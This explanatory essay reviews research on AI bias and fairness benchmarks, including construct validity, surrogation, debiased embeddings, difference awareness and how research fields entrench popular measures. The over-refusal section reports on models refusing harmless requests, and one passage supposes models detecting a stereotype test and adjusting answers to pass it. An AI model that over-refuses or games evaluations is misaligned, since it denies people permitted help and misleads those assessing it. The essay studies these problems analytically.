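In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks presented as measuring the same concept rank models similarly. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, based mostly on its description in the paper that introduced it. For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two model rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed and around 0 if they are unrelated.

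The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely outscored the median one, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model gave its answer in the expected form. One of these had instructions to reply with a single word, but the answers to 52 of its 1,000 questions were routes such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

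On the remaining 48, benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed well with one another. A reasoning benchmark matched a knowledge benchmark about as closely as it matched another reasoning benchmark. Bias benchmarks, however, often had correlations near or below zero with one another. A developer could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model did well, even though a different one might support the opposite claim.

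The results for particular groups were even less consistent with a shared concept of bias. If the benchmarks measured gender bias, BBQ's questions about gender should rank models more like another benchmark's questions about gender than like BBQ's own questions about race. Desai and colleagues instead found that the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

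The way a benchmark collects and marks answers may explain part of this. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions, short answers matched against a key, or longer answers judged by another language model. In a regression predicting how closely two benchmarks agreed, the coefficients were 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient was slightly negative. The benchmarks tested reasoning, comprehension and refusal, so the analysis does not show how much format matters for bias benchmarks.

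### Why BBQ accuracy follows reasoning

Desai and colleagues devised a relabelling test to check whether a benchmark fits a different concept better than its own. For BBQ accuracy, the statistic is

R = mean |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − mean |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

where ρ is the Spearman correlation and the bars mean that a correlation of −0.3 counts as 0.3. Suppose BBQ had correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with three reasoning benchmarks, and 0.5, −0.3 and 0.25 with three bias benchmarks. The averages would be 0.5 and 0.35, so *R* would be 0.15. A positive value means that BBQ behaves more like a reasoning test.

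The actual value of *R* was also 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. To calculate the interval, Desai and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole families of models, because related models tend to give similar answers. They had chosen reasoning as the alternative because an earlier analysis had grouped BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests, so they did not simply pick the best match out of many.

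An item in the style of BBQ suggests why: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", and only the last is correct. A model that associates men with strength might choose John. A model without that association might also choose John if it fails to recognize that the first sentence does not answer the question. As models improve at reasoning, they make the second kind of mistake less often and accuracy rises, even if the stereotype is as strong as before.

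The BBQ score that Desai and colleagues tested is an average over questions with and without enough information to answer them. Questions with enough information can show whether a stereotype overrides clear evidence, but a model needs reading skill to find the answer in the passage. Including these questions in the average therefore makes the score depend more on comprehension.

DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a similar result for knowledge (*R* = 0.14, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.24). In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and it scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of existing inequality may predict larger differences and so appear more biased, whereas models that reason better appear less biased on BBQ.

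Of the 11 releases that Desai and colleagues list from April 2025 to March 2026, two reported BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and Claude Opus 4.6 reported it alongside one other. The remaining eight reported none of the bias benchmarks in the study. The list therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's statement that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. Someone comparing these releases would have had no bias score for most of them, and a BBQ score that reasoning ability could have improved for the other three.

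### Other explanations for the disagreement

Weak agreement between bias benchmarks does not prove that they are badly made. Desai and colleagues point out that bias may have several parts, which need not rise and fall together. The Apgar score, which doctors use to judge a newborn's condition, adds up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and is still valid when a baby does well on one and badly on another. Similarly, a model might rarely stereotype women but often give worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect. Two sound benchmarks could then disagree about that model, although calling both results "bias" without further explanation would still mislead readers.

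BBQ accuracy could also follow reasoning scores because both rise with general ability, even if BBQ doesn't depend on reasoning in particular. Better models tend to do better on many tests, and safety scores often rise with capability too. Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability in their comparisons, and suggest that future studies should. Either explanation is a reason for caution in treating BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias.

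The test is also easier to pass when the original group of benchmarks is inconsistent. Bias benchmarks agree so little that any benchmark added to the group would probably have a low average correlation with the rest. A positive *R* therefore shows that BBQ accuracy is out of place among these bias tests. It does not show that the others measure bias correctly, or that BBQ's separate bias score has the same problem.

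### A benchmark that separated two concepts

Over-refusal benchmarks show that a new benchmark can measure something earlier ones did not. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, so researchers added benchmarks of harmless requests that an overcautious model might reject, such as a question that contains an alarming word. A model now has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to do well on both kinds of benchmark.

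As the scores' designers had intended, models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The relabelling test also supported the existing label for OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal benchmarks. OR-Bench's *R* was between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three abilities that Desai and colleagues tried as alternatives, so the test does not automatically class safety benchmarks as tests of ability.

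Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, using a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Researchers predicted models' answers on pairs of benchmarks from each model's ability and each question's difficulty, first using one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved predictions most when one benchmark was about refusal and the other about over-refusal. The gain in AUC, a measure of how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because a single ability that raises both scores cannot represent scores that move in opposite directions.

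Over-refusal was easier to test for than bias because test designers could name a specific failure that raised the old score and write questions that an overcautious model would fail. A similar approach to BBQ would need questions that separate stereotyping from poor reasoning. For example, researchers could replace Maria and John in the gym question with two men, and measure how much more often a model guesses when a stereotype is available.

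### What repeated testing would add

A single comparison cannot show whether or when a benchmark's meaning changed. BBQ accuracy may have tracked reasoning from the start. Desai and colleagues come closest to a comparison over time by splitting the models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. *R* was 0.12 for the older models and 0.18 for the newer ones. *R* would be expected to rise if BBQ were turning into a reasoning test, but the difference of 0.06 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

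To detect a change in what BBQ measures, researchers would have to test each new generation of models with the same questions and comparison benchmarks. If BBQ's agreement with other evidence of bias fell while its agreement with reasoning tests rose, as the formula for a score with two components predicts, they could estimate when the change happened. The other evidence should include direct tests of behaviour, like the matched applications that Abdullah X used, because bias benchmarks could all change in the same way. Researchers would also need to repeat the tests on models of similar ability, to separate a change in what BBQ measures from a general improvement in the models.

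Desai and colleagues have released the models' answers to individual questions, so another team can add a benchmark or newer models without repeating all of the work, which took about 1,050 hours on high-end processors. But some tests will stop being useful for such comparisons, because once most models score near the top, their ranking can no longer show what the benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues stopped collecting RealToxicityPrompts data early because the benchmark had so little room left to separate models, and they dropped BBQ's accuracy scores for race and gender questions that give enough information to answer for the same reason.

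## Controlled experiments on people and on models

An experiment can test what leads people to treat a score as the concept itself by changing one condition and observing the effect. Accounting researchers have run such experiments on managers. AI researchers have mostly experimented on systems instead, by taking a system that scores well on one measure of bias and examining it in another way.

### How managers come to treat a measure as the strategy

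A manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to believe that the score on a customer survey is customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, named this tendency surrogation and tested for it in two experiments. Managers made decisions for a company that used measures to track its strategy. They tended to choose whatever most improved the measure, even when that choice worked against the strategy. Incentive pay strengthened surrogation, but the tendency was weaker when pay depended on several measures of the strategy instead of one.

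A manager who earns a bonus for a survey score has a reason to raise it even without confusing the score with what it measures, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. Choi and colleagues therefore removed the incentive in one case and, in another, changed it so that managers gave up money by maximising the measure. The tendency persisted in both cases, so greed cannot be the whole explanation.

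They attribute surrogation to a more general habit called attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. This happens when the quantity people care about is hard to assess, a related quantity comes easily to mind, and they do not consciously reject the swap. A toxicity score fits this description well because it is easy to read, while it is hard to judge how abusive a model's million outputs are.

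In 2013 the same team found that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy. Discussing the strategy without helping to choose it did not seem to have the same benefit.

Later experiments supported and extended these findings. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that when people's pay depended on one measure, they distorted their decisions to improve it and then changed their beliefs about how strongly it affected the outcome, possibly to avoid feeling inconsistent. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced both effects. This suggests that people who start by gaming a measure may later come to believe in it. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found that managers could surrogate on a measure simply because they had received it, even when their pay did not depend on it. Tayler co-wrote that study and the original ones, so Bentley's study provides more independent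 support.

Surrogation can also be deliberate. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that executives designed dashboards so that the managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. Those managers believed the dashboards improved performance, but their belief is weaker evidence than a measured improvement. A company might still benefit if its executives remember the strategy and revise the dashboard when the two diverge, but a research field usually has nobody to do this.

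No published experiment appears to test AI researchers for surrogation, so whether these results apply to them depends on how similar their situation is to that of the experiments' participants. Researchers also work with abstract goals and concrete scores, and a better score can help them publish. But they are trained in measurement, and their reviewers may object to a poor proxy. The 2013 result suggests that people who introduce a benchmark, and so choose what it should measure, may be less prone to surrogation than people who adopt it later. This would fit the histories of Perspective and the four-fifths rule, in which later users dropped the caveats, although they may just have known less about the measure.

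A fairly simple, direct test would have researchers read about two models and decide which was less biased. One model would have the better bias score, and the other would do better by the benchmark's written definition of bias. The experimenter would randomly assign which researchers saw the scores and which helped write the definition beforehand.

### What remained in debiased word embeddings

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to measure and remove gender bias in word embeddings. They defined a word's bias by how far it lies along the direction from "she" to "he":

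bias(w) = w · (he − she)

Their method removes this component from every word that is not gendered by definition, so that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings, called GN-GloVe, that concentrate gender information in one coordinate that can be removed. They defined bias the same way, and both methods greatly reduced bias under that definition.

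Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that both methods mostly hide the bias, because words that were close together before debiasing stay close together. Some algebra shows why. Suppose two words have a cosine similarity of *c*, and that their components along the gender direction are *a* and *b*, with every vector scaled to length 1. After the gender component has gone, their similarity is

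c′ = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If "nurse" and "receptionist" had a similarity of 0.60 and each had a component of 0.25 towards "she" (invented numbers), removing that component from both words would lower their similarity only to 0.57. A program could no longer link "nurse" directly to women, but it could still link the word to other jobs that people associate with women.

Gonen and Goldberg tested how much of the original pattern remained. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure and had a program sort all 1,000 into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in either test. In a third test, they correlated each word's original bias with the share of its neighbours that had leaned male or female.

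| Test | Bolukbasi's method: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary version | Debiased version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In both debiased embeddings, men's and women's names still had significant links to stereotyped subjects on WEAT, a test of associations between sets of words.

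The experiment does not depend on sorting words into groups being a better measure of bias than the gender direction, which a defender of debiasing could dispute. The male and female labels come from the original measure, so anyone who accepted its scores before debiasing should also accept that most of the information in them can still be recovered afterward. The comparison for Bolukbasi's method uses the same embedding before and after debiasing, so it shows what the method changed and what it left unchanged.

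Gonen and Goldberg's 92.5% figure probably overstates how much stereotyping survived. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp", which would group together by topic in any useful embedding. The result also does not show how much harm remains. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could pick up the remaining cues, but they did not build one, and bias inside an embedding is often a poor guide to bias in applications.

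A longer version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper had mentioned the problem, calling it "indirect bias", but had not measured its extent. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless used the gender direction as their definition of bias. Gonen and Goldberg call the direction a great indicator of bias, but "only an indicator", and they praise the original work for bringing the problem to the field's attention.

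### Biased associations in models that pass explicit tests

Language models can also look unbiased on one kind of test and biased on another. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) begins with GPT-4, which showed little or no bias on three existing benchmarks. For example, it declined to guess on 98% of BBQ questions that lacked enough information to answer.

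They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models lists of words and told them to write one of two names or group labels after each word. The score is the share of words in one category that a model pairs with the group stereotypically linked to it, plus the same share for a second category, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and the maximum is 1. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a response about race, it scored 1 by pairing all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

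Across 33,600 prompts, Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make related decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to model size.

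This experiment is weaker evidence about cause than the one on embeddings. Bai and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values suppresses open prejudice but leaves the associations in place. However, they did not test the same model before and after such training, or change a model's associations to see whether its decisions changed. They also designed the decisions to match the word lists and to seem socially harmless, so some agreement between the two tests is unsurprising. In Abdullah X's later test of newer models, strong associations with surnames often had almost no effect on decisions.

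*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, called the two measures "LLM Implicit Bias" and "LLM Decision Bias". In the reverse of the renaming stage of substitution, the published version changed these names to "LLM Word Association Test" and "LLM Relative Decision Test", which describe what the models do.

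The cautious name is appropriate because psychologists dispute what the Implicit Association Test, on which the word test is based, measures in people. Some think it detects unconscious attitudes. Others think it detects associations that people absorb from their surroundings, regardless of what they believe. Apsel and Jones (2026) explain this dispute in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave the word test to models with and without step-by-step reasoning, using 15 of the stereotypes. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 0.52 to 0.49.

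Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near unpleasant words. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the same way, so it does not seem to weaken associations in general. Perhaps some models detect a stereotype when they reason about the list and adjust their answers. If so, they could come to pass the word test as GPT-4 passed the explicit tests, and a low score would no longer show that the associations had gone.

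### Questions on which identical treatment is wrong

Many bias benchmarks check whether a model's answer stays the same when the researcher changes the group a question mentions. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as rewarding models that treat groups identically. They argue that this approach is popular partly because it is easy, because a researcher can swap one group for another without studying the history or context.

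Treating groups identically is sometimes wrong. An American clothing shop that bans headwear for its staff may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They built eight benchmarks to test it, each with 1,000 questions whose right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 whose right answer does not. Four benchmarks concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on values, such as whether an underrepresented group should get extra help to enter a profession.

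They use two scores:

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

*A* is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between groups, and *W* is the number on which it distinguishes between groups when it should treat them alike. A model that singled out the right group whenever a difference mattered, but also singled out a group in every other question, would have a perfect DiffAware score and a CtxtAware score of only 0.5.

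Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Wang and colleagues then tested three models with four prompts that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias. DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case, and the main exception was questions about asylum. One prompt told the models to answer as though they did not know anyone's protected characteristics, so a lower score with that prompt only shows that the models followed the instruction. The prompts that simply asked for unbiased answers are more informative, because they left the models to interpret "unbiased".

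In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with ten models on the four benchmarks that depend on values. One of their prompts asked the models to make sure their answers were unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. The table gives averages over the ten models. Overall accuracy covers both kinds of question.

| Subject of the questions | DiffAware without the prompt | With it | Overall accuracy without the prompt | With it |
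|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 8% | 29% | 30% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% | 17% | 60% | 56% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 32% | 55% | 57% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 13% | 65% | 56% |

The prompt lowered DiffAware in 37 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. On affirmative action, however, overall accuracy hardly changed, because the models made more mistakes on questions that called for a distinction but fewer on questions that called for equal treatment. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, fell from 77% to 5% on the first kind of question and rose from about 44% to 100% on the second. A benchmark with only equal-treatment questions would have recorded a large improvement in fairness.

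Someone who opposes affirmative action could reply that Luna did become fairer. The experiment can't settle that disagreement because its answer key depends on the assumption that affirmative action is sometimes justified. The factual questions avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation. When a prompt asked it to be fair, the model answered that neither sex was overrepresented. People with different ideas of fairness can agree that the new answer is false. However, the prompts affected the factual benchmarks much less, so the clearest errors were less common.

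The researchers asked the same questions with and without each prompt, so they could attribute the changes to the prompts. They did not test whether training a model to do well on ordinary bias benchmarks has the same effect. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Wang and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and found that both scores improved.

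### When the second measure is also in doubt

Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks have passed tests of construct validity, so the second measure in these experiments may be faulty too. It is still useful if it captures some part of the concept that the first measure misses, even if it is no better overall. The factual questions about group differences do this, because people can look up the answers. It is less clear that the word association test does, because its connection to harmful decisions remains uncertain.

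A new measure can also become a poor substitute for the concept. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve difference awareness with a prompt that asks a model to decide whether group membership matters before it answers. On affirmative action, average DiffAware rose from 57% to 85%, but overall accuracy stayed at 55%. Eight of the ten models decided that group membership mattered in more than 96% of the questions, although it mattered in only half. Judged by DiffAware alone, the prompt would have looked successful on affirmative action. It did raise overall accuracy for harmful assumptions and offensive phrases.

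Zhang and colleagues believe models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out whether a difference matters, much as people do in attribute substitution. To test this, they told the models, rightly or wrongly, whether group membership mattered. The right answer helped greatly on affirmative action, where Luna's DiffAware score was 92% with it and 42% with the wrong one. On harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, the right and wrong answers often led to similar results, which suggests that recognising when a difference mattered was not the models' only difficulty.

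The form of the question also affects the result. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the same eight benchmarks but asked models only whether a correct answer required recognising a difference between groups. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" 88.6% of the time, although "yes" was correct for only about half of the questions. A model can therefore appear to ignore group differences in one format and overreport them in another, so a low DiffAware score does not establish a general preference for equal treatment.

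Wang and colleagues had intended their questions for evaluation, not training. Pan and colleagues trained models on some of them and tested the models on others. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but some of its explanations became more harmful. In one example, a model had wrongly said that a Catholic diocese could not favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. After training, it gave the right answer but justified it by claiming that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. This counted as an improvement in accuracy. Further training on safer explanations removed 72.6% of the cases in which Pan and colleagues had found more harm, while accuracy stayed at about 69%. They had identified those cases with a toxicity classifier and a language model as judge, and about 28% of the flagged cases were false alarms.

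## How research communities keep a measure in place

A field can keep using a measure even if everyone knows its faults, because each researcher has reasons to use whatever the others use. A measure of bias or toxicity could stay in place through five feedback loops, in which using the measure makes further use more likely. The evidence is much better for some loops than for others.

| Loop | How use begins | How use leads to more use |
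|---|---|---|
| Comparability | A team tests a successful method on a convenient dataset | Later teams need the same dataset to show that their methods are better |
| Software defaults | A programmer builds a measure or threshold into a tool | The tool's users report it, and other programmers copy it |
| Prestige | Researchers rank systems on a leaderboard | A high rank brings citations, which draw more researchers to the leaderboard |
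| Model releases | A company advertises its model's score | Rivals advertise their scores on the same test |
| Regulation | Officials look for an established test | Companies have to report the result, which establishes the test further |

### Comparability and software defaults

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace the comparability loop to the early 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs were studying how computers could recognise handwriting. They had 50 people write the alphabet and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and wrote that a formal standard should be more complete.

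Orr and Kang conclude that researchers came to overlook these limits. Their history gives good evidence that laboratories requested the data and compared results on it, but less evidence that researchers forgot the limits. The loop can continue without forgetting, since at least one fairness paper used the COMPAS data for comparison while accepting the objections to it.

Later datasets also have to compete with the first one. Orr and Kang cite an ethnography by Jaton, who worked with a team building a new dataset for saliency detection (finding the parts of an image that stand out). Researchers often build such datasets to correct the faults of older ones, but they usually have to report results on the old benchmark too, so the new data only supplement it.

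Researchers can then mistake frequent use of a benchmark for quality control, which Orr and Kang call "peer-washing". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the European Commission, reviews about a decade of criticism of benchmarks. It cites a finding that most influential benchmarks were released as preprints without rigorous peer review, so researchers who trust a benchmark because it is well known may be relying on checks that nobody carried out. But the review is a poor guide to how common such problems are, because Eriksson and colleagues started from one critical article, followed its references and citations to about 110 others, and left out papers that merely introduced or applied a benchmark.

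Software can spread a measure even among people who have no earlier result to compare with. Fairness toolkits spread the 80% threshold from American hiring guidelines this way, and one data scientist copied it from one toolkit to use with another. That case documents every step of the loop except the last, in which other people copy the result. It also cannot show how often users follow a default.

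Evaluation suites, which run many benchmarks together, can work as defaults too. Branford and Kraft point out that RealToxicityPrompts became part of larger suites, bringing Perspective's scores with it. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) argues for suites partly on the grounds that choosing fairness benchmarks takes specialised knowledge, which many AI researchers lack. But it also observes that people often assemble suites from whatever is convenient. A researcher may therefore trust a suite's designers to have chosen benchmarks carefully when they chose them for convenience.

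### Prestige

The Netflix Prize shows how much effort a leaderboard can attract. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Orr and Kang report that more than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and that some spent the final hours refreshing the leaderboard. The winning team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the combination because the gain did not seem worth the engineering work. By then Netflix had begun streaming films and cared more about what people would keep watching than about how they would rate it.

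The prize money makes this an imperfect test of prestige. In academic research the reward is publication, and Eriksson and colleagues quote a complaint that publication in AI depends on numbers "and little else". They also cite Koch and Peterson's argument that researchers who need record accuracy to publish in leading venues will choose small improvements to proven methods. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the decline of older approaches, such as support vector machines, after about 2014. But deep learning also did better on many practical problems, so some of that decline would have happened without leaderboards.

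The link from rank to citations is the least certain. The method at the top of a leaderboard is often better than the others, and people might cite it for that reason alone. A researcher could test this by comparing methods that narrowly took first place with methods that narrowly missed it. If the winners were no better on other data but received many more citations, the rank itself would be the likely cause.

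Branford and Kraft stress that the prestige loop does not depend on bad intentions, since a young researcher who ignores the leading benchmark may find that nobody reads the work. They nevertheless call the result an avoidable injustice, because large companies have the money and visibility to change how the field evaluates systems. This part of their article is a philosophical argument with no new data. A large company could plausibly start a new benchmark, but it is less clear that it could persuade its rivals to give up an old one.

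### Company announcements and regulation

Companies now publicise new models mainly in press releases and blog posts. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, including 38.5% that appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a 2025 mathematics competition called AIME, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. If developers copy one another's choice of benchmarks, this keeps at most a few benchmarks in place.

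The announcements also show a less familiar substitution, in which the test stays the same but the concept it is said to measure changes. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. Some developers called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was meant for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check. Developers now highlight high scores on it as achievements.

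Published criticism may do little to stop a benchmark from spreading. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that review. Baack and colleagues infer that criticism has little effect on popularity. But the exam was new that year, so its use would probably have grown anyway, and it might have grown faster without the criticism.

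The benchmarks that companies report when they release models are mostly tests of ability. For most of the recent releases that Desai and colleagues listed, developers reported none of the bias benchmarks in the study, so company announcements probably do little to entrench such benchmarks. Developers can still influence which abilities count. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release.

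Regulators could make a benchmark harder to abandon. Eriksson and colleagues list several articles of the European Union's AI Act that rely on benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, and to help officials identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These articles do not name a benchmark for bias, so any link between the Act and a particular bias measure is an assumption. New York City's hiring law is a clearer case because it requires employers to publish impact ratios, but nobody has shown that compulsory reporting leads researchers to use the ratio more.

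### What popularity would mean if researchers copied one another

A simple model shows why a popular measure need not be a good one. Suppose measures *A* and *B* have each been used once, and each new paper uses one of them with probability proportional to its past use. The first paper is equally likely to use either. If it uses *A*, then *A* has two of the three uses, and the second paper uses *A* with probability 2/3. The chance that both papers use *A* is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both use *B* is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

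The same pattern holds for any number of papers. The probability that *n* papers pick *A* exactly *k* times, in one particular order, is

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. Every possible count is therefore equally likely, and in the long run *A*'s share of use is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the time, one measure ends up at least three times as popular as the other, although nobody ever preferred it.

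In this model, early luck matters most. If the first eight papers all pick *A*, the chance that *B* will have the larger share in the long run is only 1 in 512. Researchers in the model have not compared the two measures, so a measure's popularity is not evidence for or against its validity. An outsider who saw nine uses of *A* and one of *B* might still reasonably think that researchers had compared them and chosen *A*.

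Popularity may have a stronger effect than this, for instance because reviewers insist on the leading benchmark. Suppose the probability that a paper uses a measure is proportional to the square of that measure's past uses. When *A* has three uses and *B* has one, the next paper uses *A* with probability 9/10 instead of 3/4. Eventually every new paper uses the same measure, and chance determines which one. There is a 54% chance that all later papers use the same measure as the first.

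Now suppose that in a tenth of papers, researchers ignore popularity and judge the evidence, that they choose *A* in 70% of those papers, and that in the remaining papers researchers copy.

| How papers choose | Long-run share of *A* |
|---|---|
| All copy, in proportion to past use | Equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% |
| All copy, in proportion to the square of past use | 0% or 100% |
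| A tenth judge the evidence and the rest copy in proportion to past use | 70% |
| A tenth judge the evidence and the rest copy in proportion to its square | About 8% or about 97% |

In the third row, popularity eventually reflects the opinion of researchers who looked at the evidence, but extremely slowly. If researchers judge for themselves in a tenth of papers, halving the average gap between *A*'s current share and 70% takes about a thousand times as many papers as the field has already published. If they do so in half of papers, it takes four times as many as the field has already published. In the last row, if early luck goes against the better measure, its share can stay at about 8% indefinitely, even though most informed researchers prefer it.

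Real fields may not behave like the model, because researchers can report several measures at once and new measures keep appearing. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority came into wide use. Copying would produce that pattern, but so would researchers avoiding bad benchmarks, if most benchmarks are bad. Usage counts cannot distinguish these explanations, which supports Eriksson and colleagues' advice that regulators should not choose benchmarks by their citations.

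### The case for shared benchmarks

Without shared data, researchers can't easily check one another's results. Before Highleyman and Kamentsky circulated their handwritten characters, each laboratory tested its handwriting program on its own samples. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for one method. When Highleyman and Kamentsky ran the method on their own data, it recognised only 19.6% of the characters. Bledsoe then retested it on the shared data, training it on the handwriting of 40 people and testing it on that of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first time anyone had split a dataset into training and test portions, which is now standard practice.

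Shared tests also helped AI research recover from a loss of trust. Funding collapsed in the 1970s after a series of exaggerated promises. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, began a new programme in which a separate government institute tested every system on the same data, so funders no longer had to rely on a laboratory's own account of its progress. Researchers complained that it was like "being in first grade again", but some laboratories later joined without DARPA funding. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) credits the linguist Mark Liberman with naming this arrangement the common task framework.

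The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on their record, writing in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". His main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers competed intensely on it for nearly a decade, and scores on it continued to reflect real improvements in image recognition. Goodhart's law suggests that the benchmark's usefulness should have declined much faster.

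One reason may be that a ranking can be right when the scores are wrong. Hardt took up both annotators' errors and the reliability of rankings outside the original test in a 2024 talk, ICLR's *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), which presented results that challenge conventional wisdom. A short calculation shows how errors can be harmless. Suppose that a test has yes-or-no questions and that a share *e* of the answers in its key are wrong at random. A model whose true accuracy is *a* will on average score

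a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

which rises with *a* as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, a model that is really right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still comes first.

This defence depends on the errors being random. Annotators who share a prejudice will make errors in the same direction, and a model that has learned the prejudice will score higher because of them. Suppose again that a tenth of the annotators' answers are wrong, but that a second model reproduces 90% of those wrong answers and is right on 85% of the other questions. It scores 85.5% and beats the first model's 82%, although it is right only 77.5% of the time. Toxicity labels contain errors of this kind when annotators mistake harmless African American English for abuse.

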